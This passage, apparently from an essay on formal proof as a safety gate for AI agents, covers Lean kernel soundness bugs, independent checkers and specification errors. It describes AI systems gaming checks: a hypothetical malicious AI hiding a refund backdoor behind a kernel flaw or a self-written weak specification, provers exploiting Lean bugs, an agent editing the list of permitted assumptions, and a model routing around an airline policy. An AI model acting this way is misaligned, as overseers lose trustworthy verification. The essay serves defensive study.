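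This last point is a reason to stay with source code, which changes less often. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers verify new parts of the company's cryptography library. A tool called Aeneas converts the Rust code into a Lean model, and proofs then connect the model to a formal version of the published standard. Users must still trust Aeneas, the Rust compiler and any runtime that a verified program needs. For example, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which a verified implementation of zlib relied on.

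### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Security properties that users care about can also be stated as theorems about machine code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system and applies it to libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. An agent first writes specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then search for proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so the agents searching for proofs can't weaken the theorem.

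In the protocol's handshake, called PQXDH, two devices agree on a shared secret using a method meant to withstand future quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys during the conversation. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved, among other properties, forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that the conversation can become secret again after such a theft. They describe these as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

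Most of the guarantees hold against attackers with ordinary computers and assume that the underlying encryption methods are secure. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that protection against future attackers with quantum computers comes from a separate, *symbolic* proof, which covers only the secrecy of the handshake. Symbolic proofs assume that nobody can break the encryption without the key, so they don't cover attacks on its mathematics.

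The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in a four-week project. People still have to trust the specifications and processor model that the proofs rely on, which total about 26,000 lines. That is 0.4% of the length of the proofs but as long as a substantial program, and an error there could make the theorems guarantee less than they seem to. To test the specifications, the researchers put two historical bugs back into the code and obtained machine-checked proofs that each bug violated one of the symbolic security theorems. At least those theorems, then, are strict enough to exclude real mistakes.

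The verified program is a small command-line tool linked to libsignal. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists what the proof leaves out: group chats, the Android and iOS apps, side channels such as timing, and key generation. Key generation would be an obvious target for a saboteur. If an AI system rewrote the key generator so that an accomplice could predict its output, the accomplice could read the messages even though every theorem about the handshake and the ratchet would remain true.

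## Can the checker be trusted when a capable system searches it for flaws?

The guarantees about Signal depend on Lean's kernel, which accepted the proofs. But the kernel is a program and can contain errors. If it has a flaw, the malicious AI that wrote the refund function could leave the $313 backdoor in place and submit an invalid proof that the flawed kernel accepts. The airline's gate can only check whether the kernel accepts a proof, so it would not catch this.

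If a flaw lets the AI get the kernel to accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true, the AI can then prove any theorem, just as it could with Dafny's `assume false`. That includes the refund theorem, even if the flaw has nothing to do with refunds.

### Why a small kernel is not enough

Designers keep kernels small because a short program has fewer places for a mistake and people can read all of it. Lean's designers chose simpler foundations after seeing interactions among the many features of Rocq's kernel cause occasional soundness errors. This seemed to work for years, as nobody reported a soundness error in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history.

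Most Lean 3 users wanted valid proofs, though, so they would have found a flaw only by accident. AI companies have an incentive to train models to prove theorems by rewarding them whenever Lean accepts a proof. If exploiting a flaw is easier than finding a valid proof, this training teaches the model to exploit the flaw.

A small kernel also depends on the software beneath it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes a compiler that Thompson tampered with by making two hidden additions. When it compiled the program that checks users' passwords, it added a password that Thompson knew. When it compiled a new version of itself, it put both additions into the new version, even if they had been deleted from the source code. A compiler could add a backdoor to a proof checker in the same way.

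Compilers also have accidental bugs. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported on three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so the team could detect errors without knowing the right answer in advance. They found more than 325 previously unknown errors.

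CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof, did much better than the others. Its errors were in parts the proof did not cover. Some were in the unverified front end, which reads the source code. Others came from a model of the PowerPC processor that omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. After the developers fixed the front end, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrongly translated programs.

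### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In 2026 AI models were used to search proof assistants for similar flaws. Early in the year a team using AI found false proofs that Rocq accepted. In July Patrick Hulin found a soundness error in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean version 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. According to the release notes (2026), only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the error. A metaprogram is code that runs while Lean reads a file, usually to help build proofs. A malicious one could already attack the kernel more directly, for example by changing its memory.

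The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with *comparator*. The user supplies a trusted file that states the theorem. Comparator runs the untrusted code in a sandbox, which exports the finished definitions and proofs to a file that contains no executable code. A separate process then compares the exported theorem with the trusted one and has a kernel check the proof. The AI can put anything in the exported file but cannot run code in the process that checks the proof.

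Three days after the July fix, Ramana Kumar published a proof that got past this protection as well. His file, produced with AI assistance, claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. No exception is known. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers, who had a fix within an hour.

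Lean's chief architect, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that a missing check caused the flaw. It concerned *nested inductive types*, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To process such a type, the kernel builds an auxiliary version of it, and this step dropped certain unused parts before the kernel had checked them. It was as if the airline's gate copied each booking onto a form with no box for the ticket class and then checked only the form.

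The proof had also passed *nanoda*, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust (the official kernel is in C++). Nanoda inspected the part that the official kernel missed, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated flaw. When an expression took a field out of a record, nanoda did not verify the name of the record's type. The part that the official kernel missed contained an expression that this version accepted because of this flaw.

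Nanoda's developers fixed the flaw in nanoda a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the public report about nanoda. If it had, the report would have helped an attacker against anyone who had not yet updated.

### The search that followed

Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which found six more mistakes. Lean's notes on version 4.33.0 (2026) describe some as soundness errors and others as having no known harmful effect. One of the six could also have made comparator accept an invalid proof if comparator was running only the official kernel.

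The search continued with OpenAI's internal models, and Lean's notes on version 4.34.0 (2026) describe three more flaws that made it possible to prove False. In one, the kernel stored earlier results in a way that made a new result depend on which queries had come before. An OpenAI agent used this flaw to build two different false proofs. In another, when the kernel could not determine whether an expression was a proposition, it treated the expression as not being one instead of rejecting it, much like a gate that fails open. The third was in the *runtime*, the support software that Lean programs need while they run, where a counter that tracks memory use could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data.

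| Date of fix | Class of flaw in Lean | How nanoda handled it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Missing check on nested types | An older version accepted the false proof, through a different flaw |
| 10 August | Six mistakes, mostly missing checks | Caught all six |
| 14 September | Answers that depended on the order of questions | Rejected both false proofs |
| 14 September | Unsettled question treated as "no" | Accepted the false proof |
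| 14 September | Counter overflow in the runtime | Unaffected, because it does not use Lean's runtime |

A proof can also enlarge the trusted base without any error in the kernel. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel evaluate the program. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function whose compiled code gave a different answer from its definition in Lean's logic. The security company's researchers used GPT-5.6 to find the mismatch, then used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The trick was detectable because Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one about the compiled code. A gate should compare this list with the assumptions it permits.

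### Paulson's criticism and de Moura's defence

Lean's developers had promoted independent kernels before the Collatz episode. Lean's June 2026 presentation argues that disagreement between kernels exposes errors that neither would catch alone. Afterward, Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, disputed the value of this approach. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere at great expense and that also fails to work when the first car breaks down.

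Paulson also objects to building features such as nested inductive types into the kernel, because an error in one can make the kernel accept a proof of False. Proof assistants that store proofs tend to build in such features, and he attributes several of Rocq's soundness errors to recursive functions and pattern matching in its kernel. Developers of Isabelle and the related HOL systems derive these features from a few basic rules. This is laborious, but a mistake then makes the derivation fail instead of producing a false theorem. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness errors too. He recommends that anyone who cares most about soundness use HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to write.

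De Moura, by contrast, concludes that independent checking still made the Collatz attack harder, because the proof needed two distinct errors in two programs. This protection depends on users keeping both programs up to date. He also rejects a proposal to restrict metaprograms so that nobody could express the attack, because an attacker can directly write the files that Lean reads. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input by itself, in its own process, which is possible because proofs are stored.

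Later events have partly answered Paulson's first objection. By mid-September nanoda had rejected several false proofs that the official kernel accepted. These are not quite the successes advocates of independent checking would want, because the AI search found the flaws and nanoda only confirmed that it did not share them. Paulson's second objection has held up better. The Collatz flaw lay in the kind of feature he would keep out of the kernel, and the false proofs that OpenAI's agent built on remembered answers also depended on such a feature.

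The two objections can be addressed separately, however. A project called lean-inductive-models translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms and checks the translation. It keeps the stored proofs but relies less on the features that Paulson distrusts, and it caught both of the agent's false proofs.

### When two checkers are better than one

Suppose each of two checkers accepts one in a thousand of the invalid proofs that honest users submit by mistake. The chance that both accept such a proof is

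`P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first does)`

If two checkers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a false proof, and their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. If half of the false proofs that the first checker accepts are also accepted by the second, the chance is one in two thousand, only half the error rate of a single checker.

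These numbers do not describe an AI that searches for flaws, because it does not submit proofs at random. Let E₁ be the set of invalid proofs that the first checker accepts, and E₂ the corresponding set for the second. A gate that requires both to accept lets through the invalid proofs in

`E₁ ∩ E₂`

Because every checker must accept a proof before it passes the gate, adding a checker can't let new invalid proofs through, though it may make the gate reject more valid ones. But the AI needs to find only one invalid proof that all the checkers accept, however unlikely an honest user was to produce it.

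Two unrelated flaws are usually hard to combine. If an AI puts a trick for the official kernel and a trick for nanoda one after the other in the same file, each kernel rejects the trick meant for the other. The Collatz flaw was unusually useful to an attacker because it left part of the proof unchecked by the official kernel, and the AI could put the trick for nanoda there. Lean's notice on version 4.32.2 (2026) warns of this.

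Checkers can also share flaws. The kernel *lean4lean* had the Collatz flaw because its author copied that part of the official kernel's design. Kernels that use Lean's runtime share the runtime's errors. Two programmers can also overlook the same difficult case independently, which may be how both nanoda and the official kernel came to treat an unsettled question as "no".

Results from the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, suggest that such overlaps are common. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers and variants and tested them on 97 invalid proofs. Nine accepted at least one, and six of those accepted the same one, which involves nested types. Some of the six are variants of each other, so there are fewer than six separate mistakes, but the checkers' failures are still far from independent. Yang's team, by contrast, never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same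 wrong output for a random program. Random programs rarely trigger two flaws at once, whereas the Arena's tests include proofs designed to exploit known flaws.

A second checker is most useful if its developers used a different language and method, so that the two share few causes of error. If the gate responds to a disagreement between checkers by telling the AI to try again, the AI can use the refusals to learn which tricks work. If a person investigates every disagreement instead, a failed attempt may expose both the flaw and the AI's behaviour. AI companies could also keep one checker out of training and use it afterwards to test whether a model has learned to exploit the others.

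### Kernels with proofs of their own

More testing can make E₁ ∩ E₂ smaller, but only a proof can show that it is empty. Lean's developers took the proof route in October. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that version 4.35.0 includes a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. In its strictest mode, the command runs the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels, *con-leche* and *con-ron*. It also runs a copy of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory.

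Claude wrote con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. In simplified form, the theorem is:

`con-leche accepts a set of definitions and theorems → they have a model in set theory`

A model is a mathematical structure in which all the accepted theorems are true. False is not true in any structure, so con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a proof of it. A missing check like the one behind the Collatz disproof would have made this guarantee unprovable. Despite the extra assurance, con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, with about half the computation of the official kernel in the Arena.

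The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. If a flaw in that kernel made it accept an invalid proof from Claude, con-leche could be flawed too. The Arena includes the con-leche project as a test file, and nanoda also accepts it, which reduces this worry a little.

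The larger gap is between con-leche's algorithm and the program that runs. Lean's compiler, runtime and library for large numbers remain in the trusted base. The counter overflow of September was in the runtime, so a similar error could make con-leche accept a false proof despite the theorem. Con-ron, a Rust version of con-leche, addresses this gap. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, the tool that Microsoft's engineers use for their cryptography, to prove that con-ron *refines* con-leche's algorithm, meaning that it accepts a proof only if the algorithm would.

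Con-ron relies on the same consistency theorem as con-leche, so a wrong assumption in that theorem would affect both. But they run on different compilers and runtimes, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both contain the same error. This is a better use of two checkers than pairing nanoda with the official kernel, because the proof covers the algorithm, where two programmers might misunderstand the same rule, and the second version covers the compiler and runtime, where errors are more likely to differ. Someone who relies on both still has to trust Aeneas's description of the Rust code and, if both run on one computer, the operating system and hardware. Neither checker can catch a valid proof of a misstated theorem, such as the misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture that passed six kernel checks in an experiment by Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics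 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

Rechecking also takes a lot of computing resources for the longest proofs, most of which AI writes. Claude produced its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). A mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at the result ran out of memory while compiling it (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026), and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura acknowledges that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects of this size. A gate that cannot run the extra kernels on a very long proof has to reject it or rely on the official kernel alone.

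### Would anyone notice?

Kumar's disproof lasted only three days, partly because a refutation of the Collatz conjecture is sensational enough to make experts suspicious. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a subtler case will occur within a year. Max wins if someone publishes an AI-written proof of a significant result, the proof passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who discuss it need at least 48 hours to find that it is flawed.

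Max and Thomas both expect AI systems to find more soundness errors and use them to cheat, but they disagree about whether people will be fooled. Max argues that training will favour models that cheat in ways reviewers miss. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, thinks false proofs are brittle. The exported file cannot run code, so experts can examine it in many ways, and a trick that fools a kernel will probably look strange in some of them. For example, if someone converts the faulty definition from the Collatz file back into ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

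Even if Thomas is right, his argument offers little reassurance about a gate, because it depends on skilled people having a reason to look. The airline's gate would release the refund function as soon as the kernels accepted its proof, and people would have little reason to examine that proof because nobody finds it surprising that a refund function is correct. The airline should keep the proof and recheck it after every kernel fix, because a backdoor that got in through a flaw stays in the software after the flaw is fixed.

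## What can go wrong when people write the constraints?

An AI system can satisfy a constraint and still defeat its purpose if the engineers who wrote the constraint made a mistake. Even a flawless kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, just as a flawless gate will enforce whatever rule its engineers wrote. Engineers can leave out a requirement, write a condition that nothing can meet, or use a definition that does not mean what its name suggests. They can also assume something false about the system around the gate, or forbid one route to a harmful result and leave another open.

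### Missing requirements

The airline's rule limits which bookings an agent may cancel, but not how many times the agent may pay the same refund. If a payment request gets no answer and the agent sends it again, the customer may receive the money twice without the agent breaking the rule.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar omission in IronFleet, a verified program that lets several servers act as one. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, so IronFleet has code that ignores repeats, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour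 did not cover repeats. Most people who build on such a program would expect it to carry out each request only once.

Sometimes nobody writes a specification for a whole part of a program. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems covers all data smaller than a gigabyte:

`decompress(compress(data)) = data`

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip, with the theorems removed so that the agent would not know the code was verified. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. But the program crashed on a 156-byte archive that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, because it tried to reserve that much memory. No theorem covered the part of lean-zip that reads archives. The theorem above also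 does not require the program to compress anything, so a program that returned all data unchanged would satisfy it.

### Conditions that nothing can meet

Suppose an engineer wants a rule for the two cheapest cabins and writes "and" where "or" is needed:

`for every b: cabin(b) = basic ∧ cabin(b) = economy ∧ cancel(b) → refundable(b) ∨ airline_cancelled(b)`

No booking is in two cabins, so the part before the arrow is never true and the rule forbids nothing. Logicians call such a statement *vacuously* true. A verifier would prove it for any program, including one that cancels every booking.

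A kernel accepts a vacuous theorem because the conclusion does follow from the premises. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which uses Lean to prove theorems about games, reports a test with planted errors. Six theorems had either premises that nothing could satisfy or an empty set of starting positions. The kernel accepted all six, but a separate audit flagged them. The airline's engineers could run a similar audit by asking an SMT solver whether any booking satisfies the conditions before the arrow. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the rule is useless.

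Contradictions can be hard to spot by eye. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one in CombiBench, a set of Lean math problems. A condition meant to make a number the smallest of its kind was impossible to satisfy, so the theorem had a trivial proof. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that an AI system could put inconsistent variables before a theorem to make a proof look believable.

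A test inside a program can also be empty. Chapar, another verified system that Fonseca and colleagues studied, came with an example program in which one user uploads a photo and then posts an announcement. Anyone who sees the announcement should also be able to see the photo. After checking for the announcement, the program mistakenly checked for it again instead of the photo, so the second check could never fail.

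### Definitions that mislead

The refund function must pay exactly what the airline owes. An engineer might express this by requiring the difference to be zero:

`owed − paid = 0`

In ordinary arithmetic, requiring the amount owed minus the amount paid to equal zero means that the two amounts must be equal. But Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so any subtraction that would go below zero gives zero. On a $313 ticket with a $50 fee, the malicious refund function pays $313 when the airline owes $263. In Lean, 263 − 313 = 0, so the function satisfies the rule, as would any other overpayment.

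Karazoupis used the same definition to build the misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. For even numbers n from 6 upwards, the conjecture requires two odd primes p and q with p + q = n. The altered statement instead requires

`(p + q) − n = 0`

The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every such n, because 6 − n is never more than zero. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the statement is true as written. Karazoupis checked the answers for 999,998 even numbers with ordinary arithmetic, and all were wrong except 3 + 3 = 6. Karazoupis misstated the conjecture on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often people make such errors by accident.

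Audits of mathematical benchmarks give some idea of how often a formal statement differs from its intended meaning. *Ground False* examined 367 formal statements in the benchmark ProofNet and found that 204 (56%) did not match the original problem. In six other benchmarks, the share ranged from 4.8% to 60%. These rates may not carry over to safety rules, but the wide range suggests that careful review makes a large difference.

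Of the 204 faulty statements, 104 were false. False statements are the less dangerous kind, because nobody can prove them. Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which is a natural number in Lean. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and anyone who tried to prove it would soon find the mistake. If an error makes a theorem too easy, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look again. Similarly, customers complain about refusals when a gate's rule is too strict, but if the rule is too loose, a customer who gets an improper refund is unlikely to report it.

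Even a wrong specification that conflicts with the code can survive if nobody checks the proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes such a case in libcrux, a cryptography library. The specification's `decompress_d` function used the wrong rounding constant, so decompressing zero gave a nonzero number. The code was correct. Trying to prove that it matched the specification would have exposed the error, but the project's build settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, and the mistake lasted from August 2024 until February 2026.

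Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library in *Verification Theatre*, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, a harsh critic of libcrux's developer, Cryspen. Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the company always explains what it verifies and against which specification, and that it had begun revising its documentation to make this clearer.

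### False assumptions about the system around the gate

Suppose the airline saves time by calculating refundable(b) once a day, at midnight. A customer buys an ordinary ticket at 6 p.m. on Monday, and at midnight the computer marks it as refundable because fewer than 24 hours have passed. By 9 p.m. on Tuesday the customer's right to cancel has expired, but the record still lists the ticket as refundable. The gate therefore releases a forbidden cancellation, even though the rule is right and the gate evaluates it correctly.

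Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Chapar and a third verified system called Verdi, and most of them came from assumptions like this. Eleven involved the thin layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old. Verdi assumed that every entry in its log on disk was complete, so a server that crashed while writing an entry could not restart.

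Two of the other bugs were in specifications and three were in verification tools. The worst of these was in IronFleet's build tool, which reported that a program had passed whenever the prover crashed, even if the program asserted something false.

The study also gives good evidence for formal proof. In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the procedures that keep servers in agreement. Developers of four comparable unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The comparison is rough, because the verified systems were small research prototypes and the others were large products with many users.

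The attack on lean-zip nine years later had a similar result. Besides the crash in the archive reader, it exposed the overflow in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, this sum wraps around to about 23, and the program tries to write n bytes into that space. Every proof about lean-zip assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

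### Blocking one route to a result

In the airline benchmark, customers may not change the flights on a basic-economy ticket. *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's account of how the model of that name got around this rule. In some conversations it cancelled the booking and made a new one, and in others it upgraded the customer to a better cabin, which the policy allows, and then changed the flights. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to empathy for customers in difficult circumstances. The model's score fell because the benchmark expected a refusal.

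The rule was a *proxy*: it restricted one operation, while the airline cared about a result. Anthropic stopped the behaviour with a more explicit policy, which told the model that the intent was to prevent every path to a modification. This works only if the model tries to respect the airline's intent. A gate needs a formula, such as

`change_flights(b) → cabin_at_purchase(b) ≠ basic`

This closes the upgrade loophole. Cancelling and rebooking is harder to prevent, because it involves two bookings that each look normal. The airline could forbid a new booking for the same passenger and route within a week of a cancellation, but an agent could then choose a neighbouring airport. The rule would also block an insured passenger who cancels because of illness and wants to fly a few days later. Engineers can keep extending the formula, but only to cover loopholes that somebody has thought of.

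People who write benchmarks also make mistakes of this sort. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, because the others had faults in their grading or description. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. Training an agent to match those answers would teach it to break the policy.

### When a system searches for the gap

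Fonseca and colleagues attribute the reliability of verified code to redundancy. A verified part of a program can fail only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has an error that hides that mistake. With an honest programmer, the two errors would match only by chance. But an AI system rewarded for passing the check can learn to exploit errors in the specification, just as it can learn to exploit flaws in a kernel.

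An error in the specification can let defective programs through even if the AI intends no harm. Suppose that 1% of an AI's attempts to write the refund function work correctly, and another 2% pass only because of the error. The checker rejects the remaining 97%, so two-thirds of the programs it accepts are defective, and developers would reward the AI for those too.

AI systems have already passed checks in this way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. They also report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by trial and error, relied on a bug that let Lean report success without the usual kernel check.

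*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes an agent that changed the constraint. When a check failed because a proof was incomplete, the agent added Lean's placeholder for missing proofs to two lists of permitted assumptions to get the check to pass. An audit caught this fourteen minutes later. The agent could do this only because it had permission to edit the lists, which violates the premise of integrity.

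These cases do not show how common the problem is. The edited lists were the only recorded incident of that kind in the project, and Rute described exploits of Lean's quirks as rare at the end of 2025. But more capable systems search more thoroughly, so they may easily find gaps that earlier models missed.

### How much is still independent of alignment?

The amount of harm that gets past a checker may depend on the checked system's goals, even though the checker's verdicts do not. Suppose a checker allows an agent to cancel only bookings marked as refundable, and one in a thousand non-refundable bookings is wrongly marked that way. A careless agent that tries to cancel non-refundable bookings at random will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. A hostile agent that can read the records will pick out the wrongly marked bookings and succeed every time.

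The system's goals stop mattering only if no permitted behaviour is harmful, which is the premise of adequacy. If that premise is slightly false, the gate still helps a lot. The hostile agent cannot touch the other 999 bookings, and the airline can limit the damage further by fixing the flags. But anyone who claims the airline is safe whatever the agent wants has to show that the rule has no gaps.

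Good intentions don't fully substitute for well-written rules. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in the airline's policy, apparently because it wanted to help customers. Without a better rule, an agent has to care about the policy's purpose as well as the customer to avoid exploiting such gaps.

### What a reader still has to examine

Keles argues that definitions, models of the underlying machine and provers need outside review, but that proofs don't, because a computer checks them. A failed test produces a bug report that a person can understand and confirm. A theorem covers every case, so a single mistake in a definition may undermine the whole theorem.

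People used to judge verification claims by the reputation of those who made them. When experts announced that the seL4 kernel was verified, others assumed the theorem was worth proving, and reviewers and later users examined it. Keles estimates that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than such reviewers can handle. He wants people to stop using that phrase and instead name the properties they have proved. The airline could say that its refund function always pays the price minus the fee, and never less than zero, if the recorded price and fee are correct.

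In November 2026, Xena proposed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applied them to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own claims.

| Question | How the airline could answer it | Result for the 26 files |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the claim in words? | Read the formula and every definition it uses | 13 claims on the site went beyond what the files proved |
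| Does the code compile? | Compile it in a sandbox | 24 files compiled under the newest version of Lean |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Compare the theorem and its assumptions with a trusted copy | Eight theorems used a standard axiom that the site had said they did not need |
| Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel? | Recheck the proof with other kernels | All six kernels accepted the repaired files |

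Programs can answer the last three questions almost entirely, and the failures on those questions were easy to repair. The overstated claims surfaced only when AI agents compared the site's sentences with the formal statements. Xena found a similar mismatch in a collection of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code stated these theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed it did.

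Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The Lean Language Reference advises anyone in doubt to check the statement and all the definitions it refers to. For the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom's system proved, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully, and considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence against a mistake that would make the theorem false, such as leaving out one of the groups, but not against one that would make the theorem easier to prove.

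Engineers can look for such mistakes by damaging the program on purpose and checking whether the proof still succeeds. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this by disabling random pieces of code. It rediscovered the omission in IronFleet after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on which function it altered. If the airline's engineers had required only that a refund lie between zero and the ticket price, they could delete the line that subtracts the fee and the proof would still succeed. They would then know that their specification doesn't require customers to pay the fee. Engineers can also try to prove something absurd from the specification alone. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could take the counter to any value.

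Both methods work only if somebody recognises that the result is wrong, and for some software it is unclear what "wrong" means. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state precisely what an engine should do, but what makes a seat good depends on guidelines, customers' wishes and taste. They can therefore prove some facts about a seat, but not that it is correct.

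## Can a model write the constraints without having to be trusted?

An airline's rules fill many pages of ordinary English, and few of the people who know them can write formulas. Translating such rules by hand is slow. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) builds on an earlier project whose researchers had written formal guardrails for only 23 of the 88 rules in a safety policy for an agent working with medical records. A language model can quickly draft formal versions of the rest, a process researchers call *autoformalization*.

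If a model writes the constraint, the airline has to trust that model instead of the agent. Suppose the model writes "24 days" where the airline's policy has "24 hours". The policy engine enforces the rule as written, so customers can cancel non-refundable tickets for weeks. The airline could have a second model check the rule, but then it would have to trust the second model, and the same would be true of a third.

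### Who writes the constraint and who has to obey it

The weakest arrangement is to let a model write the constraint for its own work. The malicious AI with the $313 backdoor could specify its refund function like this:

`for every price ≥ 0 and fee ≥ 0: price ≠ 313 → refund(price, fee) = max(price − fee, 0)`

The code satisfies this formula, so the proof succeeds. The check can still expose an honest model's mistakes, but it doesn't protect against a malicious model. It can also fail without malice. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for making a proof succeed has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved rather than fix the bug.

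A different model could instead write the constraint from the airline's policy, without seeing the code. The backdoor then survives only if this model leaves a gap in the same place, by mistake or because the two models cooperate. This adds protection, but it is hard to say how much, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

A model can also draft the constraint for a person to approve. The airline then relies on that person's ability to spot errors in the draft.

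An advantage of all three arrangements over a learned monitor is that the constraint is fixed before the agent starts work, so people have time to examine it.

### How often a translation keeps the meaning

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested what translators do with false input. The researchers took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems and had a model alter each one to make it invalid. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the results. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if the prover proves the translation, the translator must have changed the step's meaning.

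One altered step claimed that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct number is 45. A translation system called Kimina turned the step into this theorem:

`for every natural number x: 3^x = 5 → 3^(x+2) = 51`

No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true. When the step contained the correct 45, Kimina made x a real number, as it should have. Cornish and colleagues call this *silent correction*. It was common in all four systems trained specifically for translation. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, also did it most on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training these systems to produce provable statements causes it. Four larger general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did it much less.

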